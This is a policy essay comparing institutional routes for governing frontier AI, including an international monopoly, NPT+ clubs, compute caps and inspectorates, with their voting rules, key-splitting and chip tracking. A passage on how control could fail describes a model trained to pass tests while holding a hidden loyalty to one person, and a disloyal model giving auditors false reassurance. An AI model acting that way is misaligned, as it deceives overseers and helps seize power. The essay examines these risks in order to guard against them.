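A monopoly depends heavily on the people who govern it because its critics have no competitor to join. The case for an international monopoly assumes that it would be well governed, which is a demanding assumption. The body must keep to its mandate even when its members are impatient. No member may take control of it, and its leaders and engineers must be unable to seize power with the systems they build. Those systems must obey only people authorized to give them orders. Countries outside the body, which have given up frontier AI of their own, must still get a fair share of what it produces.

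### How control could fail

Suppose the treaty lets the body train a more capable model only after its safety team has approved the previous one. Three years pass without a new model, and governments that closed their own laboratories begin to complain. The director then starts a huge training run and calls it an upgrade of the existing model, because upgrades need no approval. Outside experts might object, but few have worked on a frontier system since the ban, and the director can reply that they no longer understand the technology.

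A member could take control without breaking any rule. The country that hosts the main laboratory might require security clearance for anyone working on the most advanced model, then clear its own citizens within weeks and foreigners only after years. The other members would keep their seats on the board but would have to vote on reports they couldn't check.

The body's leaders could also try to seize power for themselves. Today, someone who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many may refuse. If AI systems could do most of these people's work, a director and a few engineers might only need the systems to obey them. They could prepare long in advance by training a model to behave normally in tests but side with one person in a crisis. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, which studies advanced AI,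 argues that such a "secret loyalty" would probably be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts could expose it.

Even a model with no secret loyalty needs a rule for whose orders to follow. If the board is divided and the director claims emergency powers, both may say they speak for the body. The developers must decide in advance whether the model should obey the board or the director, and their choice may determine who wins the dispute.

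Outsiders could do badly even if everyone inside the monopoly behaves properly. A body without competitors can charge what it likes for access or threaten to withdraw it. A country whose hospitals and banks depended on the body's systems would hesitate to oppose one of the body's leading members in a dispute over trade or a border.

### From AI project to world government

These failures would be much worse if the body became stronger than the governments that created it. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it.

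The argument is based on the assumption that developers can make AGI do what they want. The project's governing board would, by default, decide what that is. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, build its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a similar system. The project might give some of this power back, but nobody could force it to.

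How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project needs outsiders during that time. It also depends on who runs the project. A government can take over a company on its territory before the company becomes too strong. Nobody can do that to a government's project, although other countries might threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until they got access to the model. A coalition is even harder to restrain, because it has more military power, may control the entire chip supply chain and leaves fewer strong countries outside it.

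The things that would make an international monopoly secure would also make it hard to stop. Forethought still prefers a coalition to a single government, because the other members can resist if one of them becomes more authoritarian. But this means relying almost entirely on the coalition's internal rules.

The argument is speculative, and Forethought holds its conclusions only weakly. AI might improve slowly enough for competitors to catch up and for governments to adapt. That possibility is less reassuring if a treaty creates the monopoly, because its members would have stopped competitors from trying. The monopoly's advantage could then grow for years without any sudden burst of progress, giving governments more time to object but less and less power to back up their objections.

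### The case against a single project

Someone who worries about who would control a monopoly may prefer several projects to one. When Forethought considered whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects, it found the overall effect very unclear, but guessed that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

Several projects would look for each other's faults and compete to sell better products sooner and at lower prices, so people outside the projects would get more of the benefit. A government would also work more closely with a single project than with several. The US president, for example, could give one project much more attention than any of five. The project would gain government resources and the government would gain the best AI, but each would be less able to restrain the other.

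The founders of a single project could set rules that imitate competition. They could require the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Forethought points out that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse. If a monopoly's products got worse, its customers couldn't switch to a rival, so they would depend on somebody enforcing the rules.

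The case against a single project is weaker if governments can't regulate a race between several projects, or if several projects can't all protect their models from theft. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, but it would also be a more tempting target. Much also depends on whether misaligned AI or concentrated power seems the worse danger. The note puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, but says many others put it higher. Anyone who thinks it is higher has more reason to accept concentrated power if it makes development safer.

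An international body would also be less close to any one government than a merged Western project, so a president could not easily run it like a government department. But it would have no competitors if its treaty included China, whereas a merged Western project would still compete with Chinese developers.

Forethought suggests that a single project could be less dangerous if it were limited to safety testing and pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Most of the commercial power would then lie outside the project. But its staff would still have the best model before anyone else, and thieves could also steal a model from any company that had a copy.

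### Who gets a vote

The founders of an international body would have to decide whether to allocate votes by country or by population. With one vote per country, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. With one vote per person, a government could gain power by increasing its population. This is slow today, but Forethought expects it could become very fast after AGI, especially if digital minds could be citizens.

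It therefore favours basing each country's share of the votes on its initial population and then keeping that share fixed. The shares would become less fair over time. A country that started with 20 per cent of the members' population would keep 20 per cent of the votes even if its share of the population fell to 2 per cent.

Forethought would also limit control to a coalition of democracies, mainly because it doubts that the United States would share so much power with the whole world. It adds that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while moving from a coalition with hundreds of millions of people to the whole world increases it by a factor of a few dozen at most. This argument may not persuade people in the excluded countries.

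Another argument is that global democracy could make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that a strong leader or the army could govern their country well. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent, which is still a lot of people. However, people's views on government at home don't show how their representatives would vote on an international board.

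### Deadlock or capture

The members also have to decide how many votes a decision needs. Suppose A has 40 votes, B has 30, and C, D and E have 10 each. Each member has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a proposal to pause a training run after a worrying test. A also supports a second proposal, to give its armed forces the newest model before anyone else, and each of the others has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, perhaps in return for a favour. If the members decide independently, each proposal's chances of passing are as follows.

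| Votes needed | Who can block a decision alone | Chance of a pause | Chance that A's forces get the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | Nobody | 96% | 45% |
| Two-thirds | A | 88% | 32% |
| Three-quarters | A or B | 81% | 20% |
| All 100 | Any member | 59% | 1% |

With majority rule, the members almost always manage to pause, but A has nearly an even chance of getting the model for its army. If every member has a veto, A almost never gets it, but the members fail to agree on a pause about 40% of the time. Real governments would not decide independently. If A's allies always voted together, and A's rivals were among the allies it could win over, a veto for everyone would protect those rivals less than the table suggests.

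The body could instead require more votes to go ahead than to stop, such as 75 to start a training run or release a model but only 30 to pause either. If the members disagreed, work would not go ahead, which is safer if the main danger is the technology itself. But B could then stop all work by itself and might refuse to let it resume until it won a concession on an unrelated issue. If a covert project were catching up, the other members would be under great pressure to give in.

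### What 52 per cent would buy

Under MacAskill's plan for an international project, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major ones, such as when to release a model or how to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

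The United States could therefore make any ordinary decision alone. Appointing a director and starting a training run are not on the draft treaty's list of major decisions, so both would presumably need only a simple majority, although the safety policy that governs development would need two-thirds. Enforcing the treaty is on the list and would also need two-thirds. The other members could not reach that without the United States, so it could block any action against itself.

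The balance of votes would depend on who bought the shares, because shares held by companies would carry no votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly all the other founders, or some later members, to reach two-thirds. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and the 10 per cent for countries in good standing also carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78 per cent, and could amend the treaty alone.

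Forethought's main proposal would prevent this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty leaves out that requirement, probably by oversight, which shows how easily a check on the strongest member can be lost when a plan is turned into legal text. Even with the requirement, four of the smaller founders could together block a major decision while owning less than 15 per cent of the project.

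### Keys held by several countries

Votes offer little protection if the strongest member can ignore them, so some safeguards are meant to constrain members physically. Forethought proposes encrypting the project's models and giving each founder part of the key, if this proves technically feasible. Nobody could use a model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Cryptographers have known how to split a key in this way since the 1970s. In a simple version for three countries, the key is the number 7. An engineer chooses a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by a secret amount, say 3, at each step. Each country gets one of the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two countries can combine their points to draw the line and see where it starts. One country alone knows only one point, and a line through one point can start anywhere. For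 nine founders, the engineer would use a curve that takes six points to work out.

A six-of-nine rule also works fairly well when members are absent. If each founder independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing its part or refusing to provide it, the founders can unlock the model about 99 per cent of the time, compared with only 39 per cent if all nine parts were required.

But a split key mainly protects a model in storage. To run the model, a data centre has to decrypt it, and whoever controls the machines could then try to copy it. A popular model would run all day, giving thieves many opportunities. Whoever splits the key also sees all of it, unless the founders generate it jointly. If four founders fell out with the rest, they could stop everyone from using the model, even during an attack.

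Member governments could also hold keys to training runs, so that chips would start work only after several of them had approved. This would make it harder for a director to begin a secret run. It would do less to stop someone from getting approval for one run and carrying out another, so members would still need to see what the chips were doing.

### Data centres that members can disable

The United States and the other founders would share the project's data centres. Forethought would add kill switches that every founder's leadership could use, in case the United States took over the data centres once the project had built AGI and the others needed to shut them down.

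A government planning a takeover would know about the switches and would probably disable them first. It might also copy the model before anyone noticed. To make the copy useless, the switches would have to disable enough of that government's other computers, and they would probably not be connected to them. Timing would also be difficult, because a founder that acted on a false alarm could wreck the project and perhaps start a conflict, while one that waited for proof might act too late.

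The switches would also let every founder blackmail the others, and a hacker who gained control of a switch could do the same. A milder arrangement would let each founder destroy only its own chips. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but if the United States broke the agreement, it would keep half of the computing capacity, which might be plenty to run a model that was already finished.

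### Divided offices and outside auditors

The founders could also divide power within the body. Different people would train the models, test them, approve their release and guard the data centres, and none could dismiss the others. A director planning a coup would have to win over several of them, each with their own reasons to refuse.

This works only if the offices are independent. If most of their senior staff came from one country, its government might influence them all. The offices might also rely on the same AI. If auditors used the body's best model to check that same model for hidden loyalties, the results would be unreliable, because a disloyal model could give each office a different false reassurance. An older model would be safer, but it might miss deception by a more advanced one.

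Outside auditors would not answer to the body's director, but they would find it increasingly hard to hire experts with no ties to the body. When several companies build frontier AI, an auditor can hire people who have done similar work elsewhere. Under a monopoly, almost everyone with recent experience works for the body, used to work for it or hopes to. Members could give auditors computers of their own and regularly move staff between building models and checking them. But this would spread the body's secrets among more people, some of whom might pass them to a government that has hidden chips.

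### Treaties that expire

An expiry date would stop the founders from fixing the rules forever. Forethought argues that nobody can yet design a good government for a world with AGI, and that people will do it better later, with AGI's advice. MacAskill's treaty would therefore expire five years after AGI at the latest.

The draft doesn't settle what happens if negotiators miss the deadline. If the old rules stay in force, members who like them have a strong reason to delay. If the body dissolves, its members have to divide up the most powerful models in the world, and each may make copies in advance. The draft does provide for an expert committee, if necessary, to decide when the project has reached AGI. That decision would start the five-year clock, so anyone who wanted more time would have a reason to influence the committee.

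By the deadline, the body might also be too strong for anyone to force it to negotiate. A treaty deadline can prompt governments to reconsider, but they still need some power over the body by then.

### Promises to outsiders

Forethought proposes that the project give countries outside it access to some of its models, a share of its profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, those countries would have to refrain from training frontier models and from attacking members. Half of the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them, and the other half according to population.

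Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion in one year and 190 countries were in good standing. A country with 1 per cent of their combined population would get about 0.076 per cent of the profit, or $760 million. If that country had 80 million people, each person's share would be less than $10. Cheap access to good models would probably be worth much more to them, but access is easier to take away.

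The project's members would vote on whether a country was still in good standing. An outsider that lost the vote would lose its access and its AI-related trade, and would have no AI industry to fall back on. The founders could reassure outsiders by letting them keep copies of older models, which nobody could switch off remotely. Forethought considers a similar rule, requiring a leading developer to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute accounts for how efficiently the algorithms use the chips. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, rivals would always be about a year behind. The rule would limit the developer's power, but it would also spread models that might help someone build a weapon, which is one of the main things a monopoly is supposed to prevent.

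### Spreading ownership instead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would rely on shareholders. In his model, one or more companies build AGI, and people, investment funds and governments worldwide can buy shares. Strategic rivals of the host country can buy them too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host government sets the safety rules but promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

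Bostrom thinks this could be more reliable than a new international body because it builds on long-standing property laws. Powerful people who owned shares would want those laws upheld. Rivals would also gain if the company succeeded, which might make them a little less eager to race against it or sabotage it.

Bostrom compares the model with an American national project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is 0.90 to 0.92, so the benefits would be spread more widely even if they were divided in the same way as current share ownership.

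The comparison with an international project is less favourable. If a coalition had a tenth of the world's population and every citizen had an equal stake, the figure would be 0.90, about the same as for shares. If every country joined on the same terms, it would be 0. Bostrom accepts that more inclusive arrangements are conceivable, but doubts that today's powerful governments and investors would support them, or that an international organisation could work fast enough.

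Owning shares is also different from having control. Bostrom allows for several kinds of share, which in his example carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1 per cent of the company in shares with 1,000 votes and everyone else held shares with one vote, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He says that voting rights should ideally be widely spread too, but the founders may not want this.

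The host government would remain very powerful, since it could stop the company from releasing a product and could break its promises if it wanted the technology badly enough. Bostrom warns that AGI companies may be especially tempting targets if they make enormous profits while putting people out of work. He suggests placing data centres in several countries, partly so that other governments could seize those on their territory if the United States broke its word. If AI improved too fast for ordinary regulation, he would also consider putting government representatives inside the company or setting up a partnership between the company and the government, which would leave the company with less independence to protect.

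Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. Several would be close to the present situation and would preserve competition. A single company could receive subsidies, buy its rivals and benefit from laws that denied chips to others. It would then be a monopoly with foreign shareholders but no international government, and countries that hadn't agreed to this would live under hegemony.

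### Power in a club or an inspectorate

The other two routes concentrate power too. NPT+ would divide countries into those that have advanced AI and those that don't, which Emery-Xu and colleagues think is probably unavoidable if only a few nations hold the technology. The club could also apply its rules selectively, because major powers have reasons to supply friendly states with security technology and to overlook their violations. An American ally might therefore get chips that a neutral country could not.

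Under NPT+, no member of the club would control all frontier AI. If the United States threatened to cut off a country's access, China might offer its own systems, as long as the two didn't coordinate. But NPT+ would do little to limit power within each country. A president or party leader could still take over the national AI industry, and other members would find it hard to object because the club respects its members' independence.

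An international inspectorate might be able to stop any large training run in the world. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it would have to be strictly professional, and perhaps among the least political international institutions ever created, because states would need to trust it. But officials who are well protected from politicians are hard to remove. Such officials might delay one country's projects and approve another's, or leak what they learned. Powerful states tend to fear that rivals will capture such an institution, and they would have the same fear about a monopoly.

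MIRI's draft agreement gives the United States and China equal power over approvals so that neither could use the inspectors against the other. But together they could approve their own projects and refuse everyone else's. A repressive government could also use what the inspectors learned about AI researchers against its critics.

An inspectorate would have narrower powers than a monopoly because it could prevent others from building a dangerous system but would not control one itself. If inspectors abused their position, governments could expel them and would still have their own chips, laboratories and researchers. Members of a monopoly would have closed or handed over much of this, so they would have to seize the monopoly's assets or start again.

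## How each route could begin and how they combine

A government considering an agreement will compare what it has to give up on the first day with what it expects to gain by staying out. This comparison is very different for the country leading in AI, the runner-up and countries with no frontier AI of their own.

| | Leader | Runner-up | Countries without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | Keeps its projects, loses some sales | Keeps its projects, if the leader lets it into the club | Promise not to build frontier AI, get access to it |
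| Verified limits | Stops at the cap, so its lead shrinks | Stops at the cap, but falls no further behind | Accept a cap they were nowhere near |
| International monopoly | Closes its own projects and shares control | Closes its own projects, gets a share in the best systems | Promise not to build frontier AI, get a share and perhaps a vote |

The leader gives up the least under NPT+. It gives up more under the other two routes, but these could suit the runner-up well because they offer the runner-up a position it might not reach by racing.

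Countries without frontier AI may want protection as well as access. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the great powers limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by offering security guarantees to states that complied and threatening those that did not. They also cite work suggesting that formal guarantees to share the benefits can persuade weaker states to drop out of a race. But controls that slow a state's AI development without stopping it may make the state more reckless, because a state with few chips and dangerous neighbours is more likely to skimp on safety.

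### Why a clear leader holds out

States that don't know who will win have reason to limit the race. In an example with invented numbers, two countries each value winning at 100, losing at 20 and a disaster at 0. A race has a 20 per cent chance of disaster. An agreement reduces the risk to 5 per cent and divides the benefits equally, so each country gets 60 if there is no disaster, or 57 on average.

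| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's value from racing | Runner-up's value from racing | Each country's value from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 48 | 57 |
| 60% | 54.4 | 41.6 | 57 |
| 70% | 60.8 | 35.2 | 57 |
| 90% | 73.6 | 22.4 | 57 |

The leader rejects equal terms once it puts its chance of winning above about 64 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, the two could still make a deal, because the agreement is worth 114 in total and they need only 96 between them. The leader would need at least 65 per cent of that total, and the runner-up could accept a deal that gave the leader up to 80 per cent.

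Optimism on both sides is harder to deal with. If the leader thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the runner-up thinks its own chance is 40 per cent, they will demand 73.6 and 41.6. Those demands add up to 115.2, slightly more than the agreement is worth. This may be close to the real situation, since the American government claims a lead of at least a year and China seems to believe it can catch up.

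A side payment could be extra votes or profits, like the 52 per cent share for the United States in MacAskill's plan. But the leader would be giving up its lead in return for promises, and it might doubt that the others would keep them once it had stopped racing. It may prefer guarantees it can enforce itself, such as data centres on its own territory or a key needed to start any training run. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's systems than to their own. If so, this guarantee would be easier to offer under a monopoly than under a cap.

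The leader might also change its mind if it feared disaster. If the race had a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster, a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning would get only 55.2 from racing, and would accept equal terms. Chatham House suggests that a durable system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for politicians than coordinating. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was apparently not frightening enough, because the United States and China have since agreed to talk but not to limit development. Waiting for a worse incident would be dangerous, because the next one might be too large to recover from.

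### The day after a breakdown

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that major powers prefer agreements that would not leave them at a decisive disadvantage if another party suddenly broke the terms. The three routes differ greatly in how much such a breach would disadvantage the other parties.

| What breaks down | Leader has | Runner-up has | Other countries have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club | Its own laboratories, chips and models | The same, perhaps somewhat behind | Whatever they built themselves |
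| Cap | Its chips and staff, but a smaller lead | Its chips and staff, and perhaps near parity | Few chips |
| Monopoly | Whatever is on its territory, and returning staff | The same, or very little if it hosts nothing | Older models at best |

A club leaves its members safest because they never stopped developing AI. It may also weaken gradually instead of collapsing, as happened after the Cold War when Western countries replaced CoCom, their strict export-control committee, with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that non-proliferation may need more upkeep as the danger seems to shrink. Countries outside the club are less safe because they could lose access to its systems overnight.

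The end of a cap could start a very fast race. In the earlier illustration, at the start of the agreement, 100,000 chips would take 29 days to reach a dangerous capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, three years later the same chips would need about one day. A government that learned a week late that the agreement had broken down might already have lost. Each side would therefore want a team and a data centre ready to start at short notice, and would worry about the other side's preparations.

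The location of a monopoly's computers would matter to its members. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting them in a vulnerable place, so that any major power could destroy them with a conventional strike and restore the balance of power. They compare this with Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is within reach of the leading powers. Taiwan is not an encouraging model, because a dispute over its political status could start a war.

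So the routes that offer the runner-up the most when it joins could also leave it the most vulnerable later. A great power will probably accept a cap or a monopoly only if it can keep some computing capacity of its own, but that capacity makes cheating easier.

### Whether a cap would block a monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues have another objection to caps, which would apply even if everyone complied. If AI has large economies of scale, an unrestricted race might ease on its own, because the leader would pull away, the others would give up, and everyone would have little reason to cut corners on safety. A cap would hold the leader back while its rivals caught up. In an extreme case, it could maximise the number of competitors "on the cusp of transformative advances" and prevent a monopoly from ever emerging.

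For example, suppose three developers are six, 12 and 18 months behind a leader that has just reached the cap. After 18 months, all four will have reached the cap. If each then has an independent 5 per cent chance of cheating in the next year, the chance that at least one will cheat is nearly 19 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single developer.

This objection is weaker if the cap is low. If the dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP, developers that are all at 10²⁴ are not close to it. But once better algorithms brought the capability within the cap, four developers could reach it instead of one.

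The objection also assumes that the market would otherwise produce a monopoly and that the winner would share control. The first assumption is doubtful because leads have been short in recent years. A cap could give governments time to create a monopoly by agreement. Keeping the competitors level would then help, because neither side could be confident of winning and both might accept equal terms.

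Governments might waste this time, however. A country whose chip industry was growing faster than its rival's would expect to be in a stronger position next year, so it could drag out the talks. The other country might well lose patience. A cap is therefore much more promising as a step towards a joint project if the parties agree on a deadline and the project's outline when they adopt the cap.

### Starting with a club or a halt

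Clubs can grow into wider agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that talks between the United States and the Soviet Union eventually led to the NPT, which has 190 signatories. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began in the G7 and has 40 members. A small AI club might similarly start with export controls and add inspections later.

But the NPT's inspections applied mainly to countries outside the nuclear club. An AI club would also have to inspect its own leading members, and this might be harder to arrange after the club had succeeded. If export controls widened the American lead, for instance, the United States would have less reason to accept inspectors. When they form the club, the members should probably commit to inspecting each other, even if the equipment isn't ready.

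A verified halt followed by a joint project avoids this problem, because nobody would have to race to set the project up. Under MIRI's draft agreement, countries would move their chips into declared data centres monitored by American and Chinese inspectors. A body like MAGIC could later take over some of those data centres, and it would already have a record of the chips outside its control.

The leader would have to make its biggest concession before it knew whether the project would ever exist. The treaty could end the halt on a fixed date unless the parties had founded the project by then. This would put pressure on both sides to negotiate, although a country that expected to win a renewed race could wait for the deadline.

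### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines elements of all three routes, with access to advanced chips as the main incentive at every stage.

| Institution | What it would do | How it would grow |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Oversee training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | From advance notice to approval of training runs and releases |
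| International AI Agency | Set standards, check compliance and share benefits | From joint testing by national institutes to data-centre inspections |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that meet the agency's standards | From a chip registry to security features in the chips |
| US-led allied project | Train frontier models with allies and companies | From a pilot project to most of the largest training runs |

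A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for frontier training, and a country that refused it could not import them. Stockpiling would not help for long, because new generations of chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. Unlike existing export controls, the agreement would let an excluded country regain access if it proved that it complied.

Belfield would bring rival developers into the allied project without banning them. The project would get the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively, and companies could buy them once it had moved on to the next generation. If this worked, the project would have something close to a monopoly among the allies. He models the project on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries got different levels of access depending on what they contributed. The American government would make the main decisions.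 Allies could object or leave, and would have some leverage because they make essential chips and chip-making equipment.

China would be outside the project and probably outside the agency too. Belfield cites the risk of espionage, hostility between China and the United States, and China's objections to chip controls. He leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's last phase. But he thinks an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because it would be hard to persuade allies and companies to join a secret plan for a surprise attack. The project could also show China some results of its safety tests.

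The plan has the great strength of letting governments start with small steps that are useful in themselves, but several of those steps depend on earlier ones. Belfield counted on domestic regulation becoming stricter, but Chatham House says the US administration now prefers to shield its industry from regulation. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and notes that the IAEA had no model agreement on inspections until 13 years after its founding. If an AI agency took as long, a fixed compute threshold could become useless well before the agency inspected anything.

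### A coalition of democracies or China from the start

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed starting with a coalition. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), Amodei wants democracies to coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Universal participation would come later, if at all. The coalition could start without waiting for China, and its members already control most of the chip supply chain. Belfield thinks a joint project with China would be neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of theft would be too high.

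Ryan objects that AI-assisted biological weapons and uncontrolled systems would threaten everyone, whether or not their governments had joined. Inspectors also need access to the places where the risks are, even if their governments don't trust those places. Countries are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Ryan accepts that inspection may be hard to agree on. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which had taken a decade of work. He thinks this difficulty is a reason to start designing inspections early.

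China's official position is that AI governance should be open to all countries. On 16 July 2026, it and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims include international cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no G7 or EU country, as The Business Times reports in *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

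China has since invited the main absentees. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said in November that China would welcome the United States. China also invited the European Commission, which had already joined the American-led Pax Silica on behalf of the EU, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.

The invitations don't show what limits China would accept. WAICO's stated aims include safety but not caps or inspections. According to China Daily, a speaker said that China had firmly rejected closed and exclusive development and "technological monopolies". He may have meant American dominance, but an international monopoly would also keep frontier development closed to everyone else. Zhang (2026) writes in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* that much of China's industry emphasises open-weight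 models, which would be hard to reconcile with non-proliferation.

Most developing countries would rather not choose a side. Zhang thinks they mainly want affordable AI and the freedom to deal with both powers. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Competition between the two groups could get these countries better offers, but it could also make non-proliferation harder if each group supplied technology that the other wanted to restrict.

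The choice of members depends on the route. A coalition can run export controls, test its own models and keep a chip registry without China. A cap on development would achieve little without China, because the members would stop while their main rival continued. The same applies to a monopoly, unless the coalition gets so far ahead that China gives up.

A coalition that plans to invite China later may want to offer less the further ahead it gets. Meanwhile, China's own chip industry would grow outside any registry. So it would be better to include China early in talks about caps and inspections, even if allies began work on standards and security without it. These talks would not require anyone to share models or training methods.

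### NPT+ as the most feasible regime

Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+ "the most feasible" of the multilateral regimes, partly because it needs less agreement at the start. They suggest that non-proliferation may be a necessary foundation for governing AI, but say it would not be enough if club members kept taking large risks to get ahead of each other, which they consider plausible.

They conclude that nobody can yet know which of their four models, including NPT+ and hegemony, would be most effective, and that the eventual regime may combine several. Their abstract also leaves open which regime is most feasible, so the most consistent reading is that NPT+ looks easiest to start now, but that conditions may change.

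Part of their case has already weakened, because they assume that many of the important countries are in the club, but the United States keeps China out. Export controls without China may still be the easiest policy to start with, but they are only part of NPT+.

### Early steps that help all three routes

Tracking advanced chips would help whichever route governments chose. A club needs to know whether exports have reached forbidden buyers, a cap requires counting each country's chips, and a monopoly has to find rival projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend building tracking hardware into the chips and requiring sellers to identify their customers. They argue that this would make breakout harder and allow later inspections to be less intrusive. Belfield thinks a basic registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

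Protecting models from theft is just as widely useful, because a stolen model can undermine any of the agreements. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, where level three should stop most criminal groups and insiders. No AI company had reached level three when he wrote in 2024. To reach the top level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, companies would need government help. They would also have to accept strict vetting and working conditions that could drive researchers away.

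Governments could also pay for research on inspection equipment that rivals would trust and on keys that require several countries to approve a training run. National testing institutes could agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, which would give governments better evidence about the risks they are bargaining over. Common standards for civilian AI would also help, especially if countries refused products that didn't meet them, as they do in aviation. But Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that civilian standards would not stop a military race.

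Even chip tracking isn't neutral between the United States and China. Belfield's six companies are American or Taiwanese, and he wants the registry partly to enforce export controls against China. If the Chinese government saw the registry as a weapon, it would have more reason to buy chips from Huawei and leave them unregistered. The United States could make the registry more useful for a future agreement by offering China a reciprocal arrangement in which each country records its own chips in the same format and lets the other check a small sample.
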